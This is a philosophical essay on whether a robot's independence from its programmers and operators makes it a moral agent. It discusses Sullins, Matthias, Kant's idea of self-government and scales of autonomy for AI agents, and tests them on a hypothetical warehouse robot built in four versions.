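# Robot autonomy as independence from programmers and operators: what it shows about moral agency

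## Robots, agents and blame: the background

An autonomous robot chooses at least some of its actions without a person directing each step. In the 2000s several philosophers argued that a robot with enough independence from the people who built and ran it could be a candidate for moral agency, meaning that its acts could count, morally, as its own. They were arguing against the older and still very common view that a machine is a tool. When someone is injured with a hammer, people blame the person who swung it, or the factory if the head flew off because it was badly fitted, but not the hammer itself.

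In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, the philosopher Sullins describes the user, tool and victim model of technology. One person uses the technology and another suffers the effects, and the morality of the situation lies entirely with the users and designers. On this model, a robot is at best an instrument of somebody else's moral interests.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes how the ordinary view divides blame between a machine's operator and its manufacturer. The operator is responsible when the machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. The operating manual marks this boundary by describing what behaviour to expect, which gives the operator control. Matthias applies this even to a candle, whose "manual" is only common knowledge. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible for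 the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

### Where the tool model strains

Most industrial robots fit this scheme easily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the typical factory robot still follows a completely defined script in a tightly controlled space, with minimal sensing and no learning. Problems arise when the robot selects its own next action. Even a robot vacuum cleaner does this in a small way, since its owner switches it on but the machine determines its own path across the floor.

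Sullins supports this point with the example of guide dogs. If technology is the manipulation of nature to human ends, a domesticated dog is a very old technology. Yet when a guide dog does its work well, people praise both the trainer's skill and the dog. "User and tool" is a poor description of the relationship between the trainer, the dog and the blind person.

How much this shows about robots depends on why the dog deserves praise. Sullins offers two reasons. The first is that a thing that performs its function well may share in the moral value of what it helps to bring about, but a well-made white cane would then earn the same credit. The second, more contentious reason is that the dog has wants and a welfare of its own, and with them some modest autonomy. Only these would make the dog more than a tool, and a robot may lack them. Sullins conceded that no robot that then existed or was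 expected soon was a cognitive match for a guide dog, though he thought some already had more in common with the dog than with the hammer. The comparison does identify a role that the tool model omits, that of a trainer who shapes behaviour without dictating each move.

The main texts of the debate appeared within about a decade. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders published *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* in August 2004, and Matthias followed in September. Sullins first published his article in December 2006. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf 2008) took up Floridi and Sanders's proposal from the perspective of the computer scientists who build such systems. *The Machine Question* (Gunkel, Bryson and Torrance 2012) collected the papers of a Birmingham symposium on AI, ethics and moral responsibility. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey 2014)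 critically reviewed more than a decade of proposals to count artifacts as moral agents.

### Telerobots and autonomous robots

A telerobot is a robot controlled from a distance by a person who makes its main decisions. Sullins's examples include deep-sea exploration robots and the Predator drone. The operator supplies the machine's intelligence and moral reasoning, so the tool model fits telerobots about as well as it fits hammers. Sullins worries that an operator far from the fighting may find it easier to decide to hurt someone, but that worry is about the operator rather than the robot.

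An autonomous robot, in the sense Sullins borrows from roboticists, uses its own programming to make at least some of the major decisions about what it does. Such robots range from a vacuum cleaner, which has modest autonomy, to a robotic caregiver Sullins imagines, which must weigh how to treat a patient. Many real machines are partly autonomous and partly controlled by people. NASA's Pathfinder vehicle on Mars, as Matthias describes it, took commands from Earth but avoided obstacles by itself. Sullins makes significant autonomy one of three requirements for a robot to be a moral agent, along with the appearance of intention and of responsibility towards others.

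### One warehouse robot, four versions

In a hypothetical accident, a robot that carries shelves around a warehouse cuts a corner beside a packing station, hits a worker and breaks her ankle. The injury is the same in all four of the following versions, which differ in how the robot came to take the corner that way.

- Version A is a telerobot. A person in a control room watches through its camera and steers it with a joystick.
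- Version B drives itself by a fixed program. Programmers wrote its rules line by line, including the rule that sets how closely it may pass a packing station.
- Version C runs on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights where version B has written rules. The maker trained the network before sale, showing it examples of warehouse traffic and adjusting the weights until the outputs were good enough. Then the maker froze the weights, and they have not changed since.
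- Version D left the factory with the same network as version C, but it goes on adjusting its weights at work, by trial and error, to shorten its delivery times. It did not cut the corner in its first weeks. It does now.

Version D uses reinforcement learning, which, as Matthias points out, removes the separation between training and use. A machine that learns by trial and error will therefore make errors while in use. Nobody wrote a rule about corners for versions C and D, but a worker watching from the packing station might be unable to tell B, C and D apart.

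### Agents, moral agents and responsibility

An agent is something that acts on its surroundings. It need not have a mind or be open to blame, so even version B is an agent in this sense. Many philosophers use the term more strictly. Brey reserves it for beings whose behaviour comes from beliefs, desires and similar mental states. On this view, John performs an action when he drinks milk because he fears dehydration, but his blinking at sand in his eye is only behaviour. The looser usage has an advantage in a debate about robots, because calling a robot an agent leaves open whether it has a mind.

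A moral agent is an agent whose acts others can judge morally as its own. Authors disagree about whether a moral agent must also be open to blame. Brey describes a standard conception that requires this. It says that a moral agent can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, that others expect it to live up to moral standards, and that it is responsible for what it does. This conception includes adults of sound mind but excludes young children, animals and machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on AI calls this a "thick" notion and adds a capacity for suffering or joy to its conditions. Floridi and Sanders use a much thinner notion, in which a moral agent is an entity that can perform actions for good or evil and need not have free will, mental states or responsibility. Two philosophers can therefore agree about everything a robot can do and still disagree about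 whether to call it a moral agent.

Moral responsibility means being a fit target of praise or blame for an act or its outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes this from duty, as in "a rich country has a responsibility to help a poor one", and from causation. A person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion has caused it, but she may not deserve blame if she had no reason to expect anything of the kind. The warehouse robot is among the causes of the broken ankle in every version of the case, but that alone doesn't show who, if anyone, is to blame.

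Accountability is the least consistently used of these terms. Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable if it is the source of a morally good or bad act, whether or not blame is fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains the idea through their comparison with dogs. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of a good act and a destructive dog the source of a bad one. People correct the destructive dog without thinking it morally responsible, and they can similarly modify or delete software. For Brey, by contrast, accountability is a kind of moral responsibility that presupposes standards shared by a community. Helen Nissenbaum, writing about computing in the 1990s, used the word for a practice in which everyone connected with a harmful outcome must answer for it.

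Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it can exist without moral fault. Many legal systems make the manufacturer of a defective product pay for injuries even if it took every reasonable care. Companies and other legal persons can be liable too, so a court could in principle order payment to the injured worker without deciding whether any person or machine had acted wrongly. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of his article, but he separates them when he notes that one can ask who ought morally to answer for a harm even where the law finds nobody liable.

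### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions that a person must meet to deserve blame. The control condition requires that the person had adequate control over the act, or performed it freely. The knowledge condition requires that the person was suitably aware of what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on the wall that starts the treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, it seems wrong to blame him.

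Most philosophers hold, however, that ignorance does not excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant. If a conspicuous sign above the button had given its real function and John had not bothered to read it, his ignorance would be part of what he did wrong. Programmers can be in the same position. Donald Gotterbarn, a computer ethicist, describes one who wrote software to move an X-ray device up and down a pole to whatever height the technician set, but never considered that a patient might be underneath. A technician later set the device to tabletop height without realising that a patient was still there, and it crushed the patient. Gotterbarn holds that computing professionals have a moral duty to consider such dangers, even where the law does not require it.

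Philosophers also disagree about how exact the knowledge must be. Some say John must have believed that Mary might break her arm, while others say it is enough if he believed that someone might get hurt. The difference matters for robots because the makers of version D may have had no idea that it would start cutting the corner by the packing station, and yet have known that a heavy machine that experiments with its routes might hit somebody. They have an excuse under the stricter standard but probably not under the looser one.

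Philosophers also count the conditions for moral responsibility differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on computing lists three, because it separates causal influence from the freedom to choose. The encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* record that some philosophers treat knowledge as a component of control. Matthias does much the same, since his account of control over one's behaviour includes knowing the particular facts that surround the act. This makes it easy for him to move from "the manufacturer could not predict the machine" to "the manufacturer did not control it". A reader who treats knowledge and control as separate conditions will want a separate argument for each.

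### Excusing the humans and qualifying the robot

Writing on robots often confuses the question of whether the people around the machine have an excuse with the question of whether the machine is a moral agent. The designers can be excused without the robot being to blame, since there need not be a fixed amount of blame to divide between them.

A case from Matthias shows why this is a mistake. A NASA technician drives a vehicle on Mars by remote control. A sandstorm hides the ground, radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive from Earth, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible for the loss, which society bears. The vehicle is a telerobot, one of the clearest examples of a tool in robotics, and it remained a tool after its operator lost control of it.

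Difficulty in finding someone to blame does not show that a robot is a moral agent. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner analysed the accidents and found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame any single person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It arose because many people had contributed to the harm, and it would arise just as easily with version B of the warehouse robot, which only follows its program.

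Sullins compares a robot's programmers to a person's parents, who influence that person's moral decisions but are not the only cause of them. He holds that the programmers of an autonomous robot remain "somewhat responsible" for what it does. If he is right, a robot could be a moral agent while its makers still deserved part of the blame, just as two people who plan a burglary are both guilty of it.

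Matthias argues only about the humans, so he sets aside whether learning machines are really intelligent. His "responsibility gap" is harm by such a machine for which no person can justly be held responsible. Even if the makers of version D could not have foreseen the shortcut past the packing station, and this excuses them, showing that the robot is a moral agent would take a further premise about the robot itself. Philosophers most often supply the premise that it is autonomous.

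## Two meanings of autonomy: working without help and governing oneself

Roboticists call a machine autonomous if it can do its job without a person directing it at the time. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant call a person autonomous if she governs herself by principles or reasons that she can examine and make her own. The first can be called operational autonomy and the second moral autonomy. Robots have had operational autonomy for decades, but it is very doubtful that any machine has moral autonomy. Anyone who argues that a robot is a moral agent because it is autonomous therefore has to say which kind of autonomy it has.

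### Working without help

Operational autonomy is by far the more common sense in robotics. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers that had "autonomy" or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords. Of these, 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 of those, autonomy meant that the robot runs without a human operator. Another 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Sullins also uses the word in the operational sense.

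The usage grew out of remote control. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of AI systems that companies build for themselves, traces today's scales of autonomy back to Sheridan and Verplank. They devised a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea robots. Engineers wanted to know how much of a job the robot could do without the operator. People chose the job, so nobody needed to ask whether the robot could choose its own.

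### Governing oneself

"Autonomy" joins the Greek words for "self" and "law". Kant defined it as the "property of the will by which it is a law to itself", and he held that such a law must be universal, so a person cannot make one up to suit herself. Autonomy in this sense requires much more than freedom from other people's control. A shopkeeper in one of Kant's examples charges everyone a fair price because it is good for business. Nobody is making him do it, but he is honest only as long as honesty pays. Because his wish for customers determines what he does, he is not acting autonomously by Kant's standard.

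Later accounts are usually less strict. Kim and colleagues describe a "hierarchical" model, on which an autonomous person can stand back from a desire, such as the desire to overeat, and endorse or reject it. On another model, people can get their values from elsewhere and still be autonomous if they can revise their decisions by moral reasoning. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which applies John Rawls's political philosophy to AI, loosely describes rational autonomy as the ability to decide for oneself what to value and so how to live. It treats this ability as possible in principle without sentience. Hardly anyone requires an autonomous person to be the uncaused cause of her own actions, because no one would meet that requirement.

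Operational autonomy means reaching a goal without help, whereas the philosophers' accounts are mostly about choosing goals. A robot could therefore get better at its task without coming closer to moral autonomy. Some philosophers look to the body to explain what makes a goal one's own, whoever chose it. An animal has to keep its body alive, so food matters to it whatever anyone else wants. A warehouse robot with a flat battery, by contrast, stops and works again when someone charges it.

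Kim and colleagues mention drones that recharge themselves as an example of "energetic autonomy". These drones look a little more like animals, but a drone does not start to decay when its battery runs out, and its designers made it recharge so it could keep flying for them. A defender of the bodily view can reasonably say that recharging is still the designers' goal.

### Independent of whom, for what and when

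"The robot is independent" is incomplete in the same way as "Anna is taller". To complete it, we have to say which people the robot is independent of, for which decisions, and at what time. Version B of the warehouse robot, the one with the fixed program, steers around the building independently of any operator, but its programmers decided during design how closely it passes a packing station, so it is not independent of them in that respect.

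Kim and colleagues' taxonomy centers on when people are involved, separating involvement while the robot runs from involvement beforehand. It distinguishes six forms of autonomy, including operational autonomy and intentional autonomy, which is the degree to which the robot pursues a goal that it represents internally. A robot that wanders aimlessly around a room has full operational autonomy because nobody is steering it, but it has no intentional autonomy because it isn't pursuing a goal. In shared autonomy, the person and the robot both take a purposeful part. Cognitive and physical autonomy cover what the robot itself does, such as planning or moving.

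Kim and colleagues recognise only one form of autonomy that applies before the robot runs. This is non-deterministic autonomy, the degree to which nobody has specified the robot's behaviour in advance. A robot with the instructions "forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre" has very little of it. A robot that receives only a destination and works out the route has more. The name is misleading, because such a robot need not do anything random. Kim and colleagues concede that its programming still determines what it does in any given situation. They have no settled way to measure non-deterministic autonomy, though they consider counting the "if" statements in the code.

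Their scheme assumes that only people act before the robot starts running. This works for version B but is awkward for learning machines. The maker of version C chose the training examples and method but not the resulting weights, and version D is still training while it works. It seems better to split the period before the robot runs into design and training. The table does this for one decision, how closely the robot passes the packing station.

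| Version | What settles the passing distance | When |
|---|---|---|
| A, telerobot | The person with the joystick | During operation |
| B, fixed program | A rule that programmers wrote | During design |
| C, frozen network | Weights that came out of the maker's training | During training, before sale |
| D, learning at work | Weights from the same training, which the robot's own trials then altered | During training and operation |

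No operator is controlling versions B, C or D at the moment of the accident, so they have the same operational autonomy. They differ in how their passing distance came about, but in all three cases people decided what the robot is for. People decided that it should carry shelves and that version D should learn to do it faster.

*Sources of Risk of AI Systems* calls it a misconception that a machine-learning system creates its own rules and is therefore autonomous, since people specify the algorithm, the training data and the task. This correction is fair, but it does not support the paper's further claim that people keep far-reaching control over the result. The makers of version D specified all three and may never have expected it to cut the corner.

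Experiments also run into trouble when they don't specify what a robot is independent of. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which greater autonomy made people trust a robot more and another in which it made them trust it less. They suggest both results can be right. The study that found more trust seems to have measured how little people intervened, while the other seems to have measured the robot's cognitive abilities.

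### Levels of autonomy for AI agents

The engineers' sense of autonomy has carried over to AI agents, software systems that use AI models to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts the recent scales by whether they measure the agent's performance, the agent's role in relation to the user, or the user's role in relation to the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the best-developed scale based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement. The TrustX framework has since adopted its five levels.

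At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator who does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. At the second level, the user is a collaborator who shares both the planning and the work with the agent. At the third, the user is a consultant whom the agent asks for advice. At the fourth, the user is an approver who steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for something consequential. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise intervene.

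Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with a single agent that keeps the same model and tools and receives the same request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the way it interacts with the user changes. They conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. An agent that can only use a calculator is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision, while a much more capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step.

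If Feng and colleagues are right, we can learn little about what kind of thing an agent is from its operational autonomy. A developer might raise an agent's level by removing a confirmation step, and it would be odd if that turned a tool into a moral agent. The level can also change without any change to the software. Feng and colleagues worry about users who lose interest and approve everything, and such a user is nominally an approver but barely observes what the agent does.

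Their proposed test of autonomy fits less well with their definition. In the test, an agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing help until it succeeds, and the least help it needs determines its level. This measures what the agent can do alone, which depends heavily on its capability, whereas the definition is about what its design lets it do alone. Their scale also does not specify whom the agent is independent of, because the "user" may be another AI system. An agent that checks every step with another program has low autonomy on this scale even if no person is nearby.

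### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

A machine can work without help even if nothing in its behaviour depends on whom it might hurt. In *Moral Machines*, the philosopher Colin Allen and the ethicist Wendell Wallach allow for this by grading machines separately on autonomy, in roughly the engineers' sense, and ethical sensitivity. Ethical sensitivity is the extent to which a machine's behaviour responds to morally relevant facts, such as the risk of injuring someone.

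They distinguish three stages. A machine has operational morality when the moral significance of what it does lies entirely with its designers and users. It has functional morality when it can itself assess and respond to moral considerations. Full moral agency combines high autonomy with high sensitivity to moral considerations. *Artificial consciousness* summarises the stages as a steady rise in both, from low to medium to high.

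Operational morality differs from operational autonomy, despite the similar name. A machine has operational morality when its ethics comes from the people who design and use it, and operational autonomy when it works without anyone directing it. A lift door with a sensor that stops it from closing on people has operational morality, because its designers cared about safety and built that concern into the door. A machine with a great deal of operational autonomy may have no such concern built into it.

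A hammer ranks lowest on both dimensions. A thermostat has a little autonomy, since it turns on the heating when nobody is there, but it has no ethical sensitivity and will let a house freeze if someone sets it too low. If the manufacturer adds a minimum temperature to protect frail tenants, the thermostat gains operational morality but no autonomy. Version A of the warehouse robot also has very little autonomy, and any ethical sensitivity in its driving comes from the person with the joystick. Version B is much more autonomous, and it has operational morality if its programmers made it slow down near people. Version D is at least as autonomous as B but could well be less sensitive, because it learns to shorten its delivery times and has no separate goal of avoiding injury to people.

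So a machine can advance on one dimension without advancing on the other. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) describes how Allen's credit card was refused at a petrol station near the coast when he drove from Texas to California. A central computer had flagged the card because he was almost 2,000 miles from home with no trail of purchases on the way. The computer acted without human involvement and took no account of how stranding a driver might affect him. Programs that advise doctors on informed consent are the reverse, since they take account of ethical considerations but leave the decision to the doctor.

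In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach gives a practical reason why a machine would need functional morality. Designers can anticipate every situation a simple machine will meet and program a suitable response, but a machine that will meet situations they could not anticipate needs some way to evaluate its options. An article in Philosophy Now puts the threshold at the point where designers can no longer predict how a system will behave with new inputs. This unpredictability is a reason to give machines some ethical sensitivity, but it doesn't show that they already have any, and version D may cross the threshold without gaining it.

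Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, doubt that machines need moral reasoning even then. They distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home must be trained to be safe around frail people, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives are at stake, but the human operator makes the decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that much of what people call "moral" in machines is really safety. This seems right about the warehouse robot, which needs to do little more than keep away from people. It is less convincing for a general-purpose household robot that, in an example from Allen and colleagues, has to choose between helping a stranger and finishing a task for its owner. That choice involves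 more than avoiding harm, though van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that people should not put a robot in that position.

Even functional morality falls short of moral autonomy. Allen and colleagues set aside whether a machine can be "genuinely autonomous" and aim for machines that behave as if they were moral agents. Later in the article they write that such machines "must be self-governing", meaning able to assess whether their options are ethically acceptable. A machine could do that using standards that people gave it and that it cannot question. Kim and colleagues use "moral autonomy" in a similarly modest way, for a robot's ability to select actions by moral reasoning. *Black Box Deployed* (2025), which is about large language models, more carefully calls the ability to handle complex moral tasks without constant oversight "functional autonomy" and states that this is not autonomy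 in Kant's sense.

In a comment on Allen's essay *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy wrote that people should want machines that act independently, "which is not the same as autonomously", and still do what a wise or virtuous person would do. These machines would not have to follow moral principles or regret the duties they had to neglect. On this view, a machine could behave very well without governing itself.

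### Replacing "autonomous" with "independent"

The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) proposes avoiding the confusion by calling machines "independent" and keeping "autonomous" for beings that govern themselves. It argues that autonomy requires self-legislation, moral responsibility and free will, all of which machines lack because programming and external inputs determine what they do. Calling machines autonomous encourages people to give up their own responsibility for what the machines do.

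Replacing "autonomous" with "independent" would make one bad argument harder to state. "The robot is autonomous, so it is responsible for what it did" sounds plausible to many people, while "the robot is independent, so it is responsible" prompts people to ask what it is independent of. People who call one another autonomous are also partly expressing respect, which an engineer doesn't intend when calling a vacuum cleaner autonomous.

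The proposal has drawbacks, however. "Independent" is just as incomplete as "autonomous", and it covers a falling rock as well as a robot that chooses its own route. Changing the word would also not settle what machines can do. If autonomy requires moral responsibility by definition, we would have to show that a machine is responsible before calling it autonomous, so its autonomy could not be evidence of its responsibility. The premise about programming also needs further argument, since genes and upbringing shape people too. Even according to the Cape Town article, the debate would change if a conscious machine could interpret moral norms and revise its own ethical framework. It therefore seems more useful to keep the familiar word and say which kind of autonomy one means.

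### A guard, a wind-up toy and four robots

A soldier guards a barracks gate and opens it only when the sergeant tells him to. He has almost no operational autonomy over when to open the gate. But he has thought about why he obeys. He believes that an army needs discipline and that guarding this gate harms nobody, and he would refuse an order to shoot a prisoner. He has moral autonomy even while he follows orders. A second guard who would obey any order might behave just like the first until the sergeant gave a wicked one.

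Kim and colleagues similarly point out that a child whose parents have grounded her has lost some of her independence but can still think and set goals for herself. The same could be true of an AI system. If it ever had moral autonomy, a rule that it must ask permission before every step would not take that away, and removing the rule would not create it.

A wind-up toy is the opposite of the first guard. Once released, it crosses the table without help. A roboticist would probably deny that it is autonomous, since it runs only briefly, senses nothing, and has no task. But a stronger spring would make it run longer, and a simple sensor could stop it at the edge of the table. Improvements like these would turn the toy into something like a robot vacuum cleaner, which roboticists do call autonomous, but none of them would make it examine its reasons for crossing the table.

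Version A of the warehouse robot has neither kind of autonomy, although the person steering it has both. Versions B and C have only operational autonomy. Version D is the strongest candidate for self-government, because it changes its own behaviour based on experience. Suppose that after the accident it learns to keep away from the packing station because collisions delay deliveries. If hitting people didn't cause delays, it would have no reason to stop. In that respect it resembles Kant's shopkeeper, except that the shopkeeper could ask himself whether there is more to honesty than good business, while version D's trial-and-error learning gives it no way to ask whether a fast delivery is worth breaking someone's ankle.

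## Sullins's criterion: no direct control by another agent

In 2006 Sullins proposed asking whether a robot is significantly autonomous, whether its behaviour is intentional, and whether it is in a position of responsibility. If the answer to all three questions is yes, the robot is a moral agent, even though it is not a person. Sullins doesn't require it to govern itself in Kant's sense. He adds that people should ask the questions at a reasonable level of abstraction, which means choosing sensibly which features of the robot to take into account.

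Sullins's first criterion is autonomy. He calls a machine autonomous if it is "not under the direct control of any other agent or user". He does not claim that robots have a more radical kind of autonomy, and he seriously doubts that people have it either.

His other two questions concern how people must explain the robot's behaviour. The behaviour is intentional if it is so complex that people can make sense of it only by supposing that the robot is disposed to do good or harm. The robot is in a position of responsibility if they can make sense of its behaviour only by supposing that it has a duty to someone, as a nurse has to a patient. The robot need only appear to have these intentions and beliefs. Sullins's robotic caregiver would meet all three criteria if it understood its part in the health system's responsibility for a patient, but he says that nobody was offering such a machine.

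The question about autonomy depends less on the observer, since a bystander's beliefs don't affect whether somebody is steering the robot with a joystick. But the answer describes the robot's relation to other people, and it can change while the robot's abilities stay the same. If the radio link to version A of the warehouse robot failed, nobody would control it, but it would remain a tool, like Matthias's vehicle on Mars. Sullins can exclude such cases only because he also expects an autonomous robot to make some of its own major decisions.

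### What passes the test

Sullins treats autonomy as necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. Bacteria, animals, ecosystems, computer viruses and simple robots all have autonomy in his sense, but he says this alone does not make any of them a responsible moral agent. The condition rules out telerobots, but ruling out bacteria depends on the questions about intention and responsibility.

Sullins's wording is looser in one place, where he writes that a machine has moral agency when its agency causes moral good or harm. In the next paragraph, he says that autonomy is not sufficient for moral agency. Taken alone, the earlier remark could imply that a bacterium that causes a fatal infection is a moral agent. The two passages fit together best if moral agency comes in degrees, and Sullins does reserve "robust moral agents" for things that meet all three of his conditions.

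Version A of the warehouse robot fails the autonomy test because a person is steering it. Versions B, C and D pass, but they don't meet Sullins's other requirements. Nobody needs to suppose that even version D was disposed to hurt the injured worker or to look after her, though she might say it "wanted" to save time. Carrying shelves also doesn't give it a role like a nurse's. By Sullins's standard, then, the robot isn't a moral agent in any version of the accident.

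The phrase "any other agent" covers machines as well as people. If a central scheduling program steers every robot in the warehouse, each robot is under another agent's direct control even when no human is on duty. In such cases, Sullins asks the same three questions about the group. The fleet might be autonomous even though no single robot in it is.

### Robots that switch, and people who only watch

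Sullins also excludes a robot that is "temporarily behaving as" a telerobot. A warehouse robot might drive itself except at busy crossings, where a person in the control room steers it with a joystick. It would fail the test while she steers and pass again when she lets go. It would be odd for a robot to switch between being a moral agent and being a tool several times an hour.

People don't change in this way. If someone grabs Anna's arm and knocks over a vase with it, Anna is still a moral agent, but breaking the vase is not her act. The same is true of animals. In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are robots like animals?* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher describes how the neuroscientist José Delgado put electrodes in a bull's brain and used a radio controller to stop it charging at him. Delgado briefly controlled the bull much as an operator controls a telerobot, but it remained the same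 bull. So Sullins's criterion makes more sense as a test of whether a particular act is the robot's own than as a test of what kind of thing the robot is.

Even as a test of acts, Sullins's criterion should be applied to whoever was in control when the collision could still have been avoided. Suppose the operator steers the robot straight at the packing station and lets go of the joystick a second before it hits the worker. Nobody is controlling the robot at the moment of impact, but the operator set its course.

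Sullins's criterion is harder to apply when a person supervises the robot. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, discusses a crash in May 2016 in which a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the car. Tesla insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". A driver who could take over but isn't steering does not seem to be in direct control, so the car probably meets Sullins's criterion then. Nyholm still denies that such a car acts independently, because people choose its destination and can stop it.

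Nyholm compares two children whose parents are watching them. One is playing with its toys because it wants to, and the other is raking leaves because a parent told it to. He calls the playing individual agency and the raking collaborative agency, since the raking serves the parent's goal. Both children pass Sullins's test, because nobody is directly controlling their movements. The warehouse robots are all in the same position as the child raking leaves, but Sullins's criterion doesn't distinguish that position from the playing child's.

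### Effective autonomy

For Sullins, a robot has "effective autonomy" if it achieves its goals and tasks without direct control. The better it achieves them, the more agency people can ascribe to it. A footnote defines agency as self-motivated, goal-driven behaviour.

By this measure, version D gains agency as its delivery times fall, and some of that gain comes from cutting the corner that leads to the accident. The measure has some merit, since a robot that keeps reaching its goal when boxes block the aisle is more of an agent than one that stops at the first obstacle.

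But success also depends on how hard the task is. If the manager widens the aisles, version B will deliver faster, but it would be strange to say that the wider aisles gave the robot more agency. An incompetent burglar is as much an agent as a skilled one, and he is still to blame for the burglaries he bungles. Feng and colleagues' scale for AI agents separates autonomy from capability, whereas effective autonomy combines them and leaves out who chose the goals.

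### Programmers and parents

Sullins's reason for looking for moral agency in the robot at all is his comparison of programmers to parents. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An autonomous robot's programmers are part of the cause of what it does, but not the whole cause.
2. Parents are likewise part of the cause, but not the whole cause, of their children's moral decisions.
3. So the programmers are not the only place where moral agency for the robot's acts might lie.
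4. So some of it may lie in the robot.

In 2006 Sullins concluded that the robot is "a possible location for moral agency". A later revision changes this to "a possible location for a certain amount of moral agency", which encourages readers to think of agency as something that several parties can divide. The revision cites works from 2007 to 2009 and has the same references as Sullins's chapter in the 2011 book *Machine Ethics*.

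The programmers of version B are not the whole cause of the broken ankle, because the layout of the warehouse and the worker's movements contributed too. The same is true of the makers of almost anything, including a hammer that bruises someone's thumb. Sullins's claim that the programmers are only partly responsible is stronger than a claim about causes and needs its own argument. The buyer who chose the robot and the manager who put the packing station on a corner might bear the rest of the responsibility.

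The claim about parents is also true, but it doesn't explain why a grown child's decisions are her own. Parents are only part of the cause of their daughter's height, since diet and illness matter too, but nobody concludes that her height is partly her own doing. They also only partly cause what she does at the age of two, when hardly anyone would hold her morally responsible. By twenty she can consider reasons, see that her parents were wrong about something and act on that. The comparison would support Sullins if it showed that robots develop in a similar way, but it covers only the parents' limited influence.

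The argument is weakest where it moves from "not the only cause" to a share of moral agency. A skier who sets off an avalanche is not its only cause, because the snow was already unstable, but the snow has no share of moral agency. Sullins writes that excluding the programmers as the sole location "leaves the robot itself", but it also leaves the users, the owners and bad luck.

An agent can do most of the work in an act without sharing the blame for it. Nyholm imagines an adult and a small child robbing a bank together on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work while the adult supervises. The child is far more than a tool, but Nyholm holds the adult responsible because only the adult is a fully responsible moral agent. Likewise, a robot's large part in an accident doesn't show that the robot is at all responsible for it.

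Sullins can fairly answer that he said only "possible". His argument does remove one reason for refusing to consider robots as moral agents, the assumption that their programmers fully explain what they do. He makes a similar point against the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, replying that upbringing programs people too. The positive case for robots' moral agency has to come from his questions about intention and responsibility, and a robot can pass those with only apparent intentions and beliefs.

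### Control through design

Sullins doesn't make clear whether a robot with a fixed script counts as autonomous. He asks whether the robot is autonomous from "any programmers, operators, and users", but his explanation mentions only direct control. Version B has no operator when it takes the corner, so it is free of direct control. But its programmers wrote the rule about how closely to pass a packing station, so it doesn't seem to be autonomous from them. Sullins presumably means to rule out only direct control, since he counts even simple robots as autonomous.

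That makes the test very easy to pass. A landowner who rigs a gun to a tripwire and goes on holiday is not controlling the gun when it shoots a trespasser, but he decided in advance that it would shoot whoever came. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon describes a drone that someone programs with a target. It flies there without further help, and the people at the target turn out to be civilians. Tollon allows that the drone acted autonomously after take-off but blames the earlier human error. Sullins could exclude the gun by requiring that a robot make major decisions, since the gun doesn't choose anything. Version B is harder to exclude this way because its program selects its movements, though by rules that other people chose.

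Programming a robot in advance can control it more thoroughly than steering it does. The person steering version A decides how closely it passes the packing station on one trip, while the programmers of version B decided this for every trip the robot will ever make. If the concern is whether the robot's conduct is its own, it is hard to see why the joystick should deprive a robot of agency when the written rule does not.

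Tollon goes further and denies that we can separate the stage in which people prepare a system from the stage in which it runs by itself. Drawing on the computer scientist Richard Alterman, he points out that developers often repair a system after an error occurs while it is running and then run it again, so its intelligence is the product of both stages. He concludes that "autonomous", meaning independent of human control, does not describe anything at the level of design. This is too strong as an objection to Sullins, because nobody was steering version B at the moment of the accident, even if an engineer corrects its rules the next day. But Tollon's argument does show that knowing nobody controlled a system at one moment tells us little about how much of its behaviour came from people.

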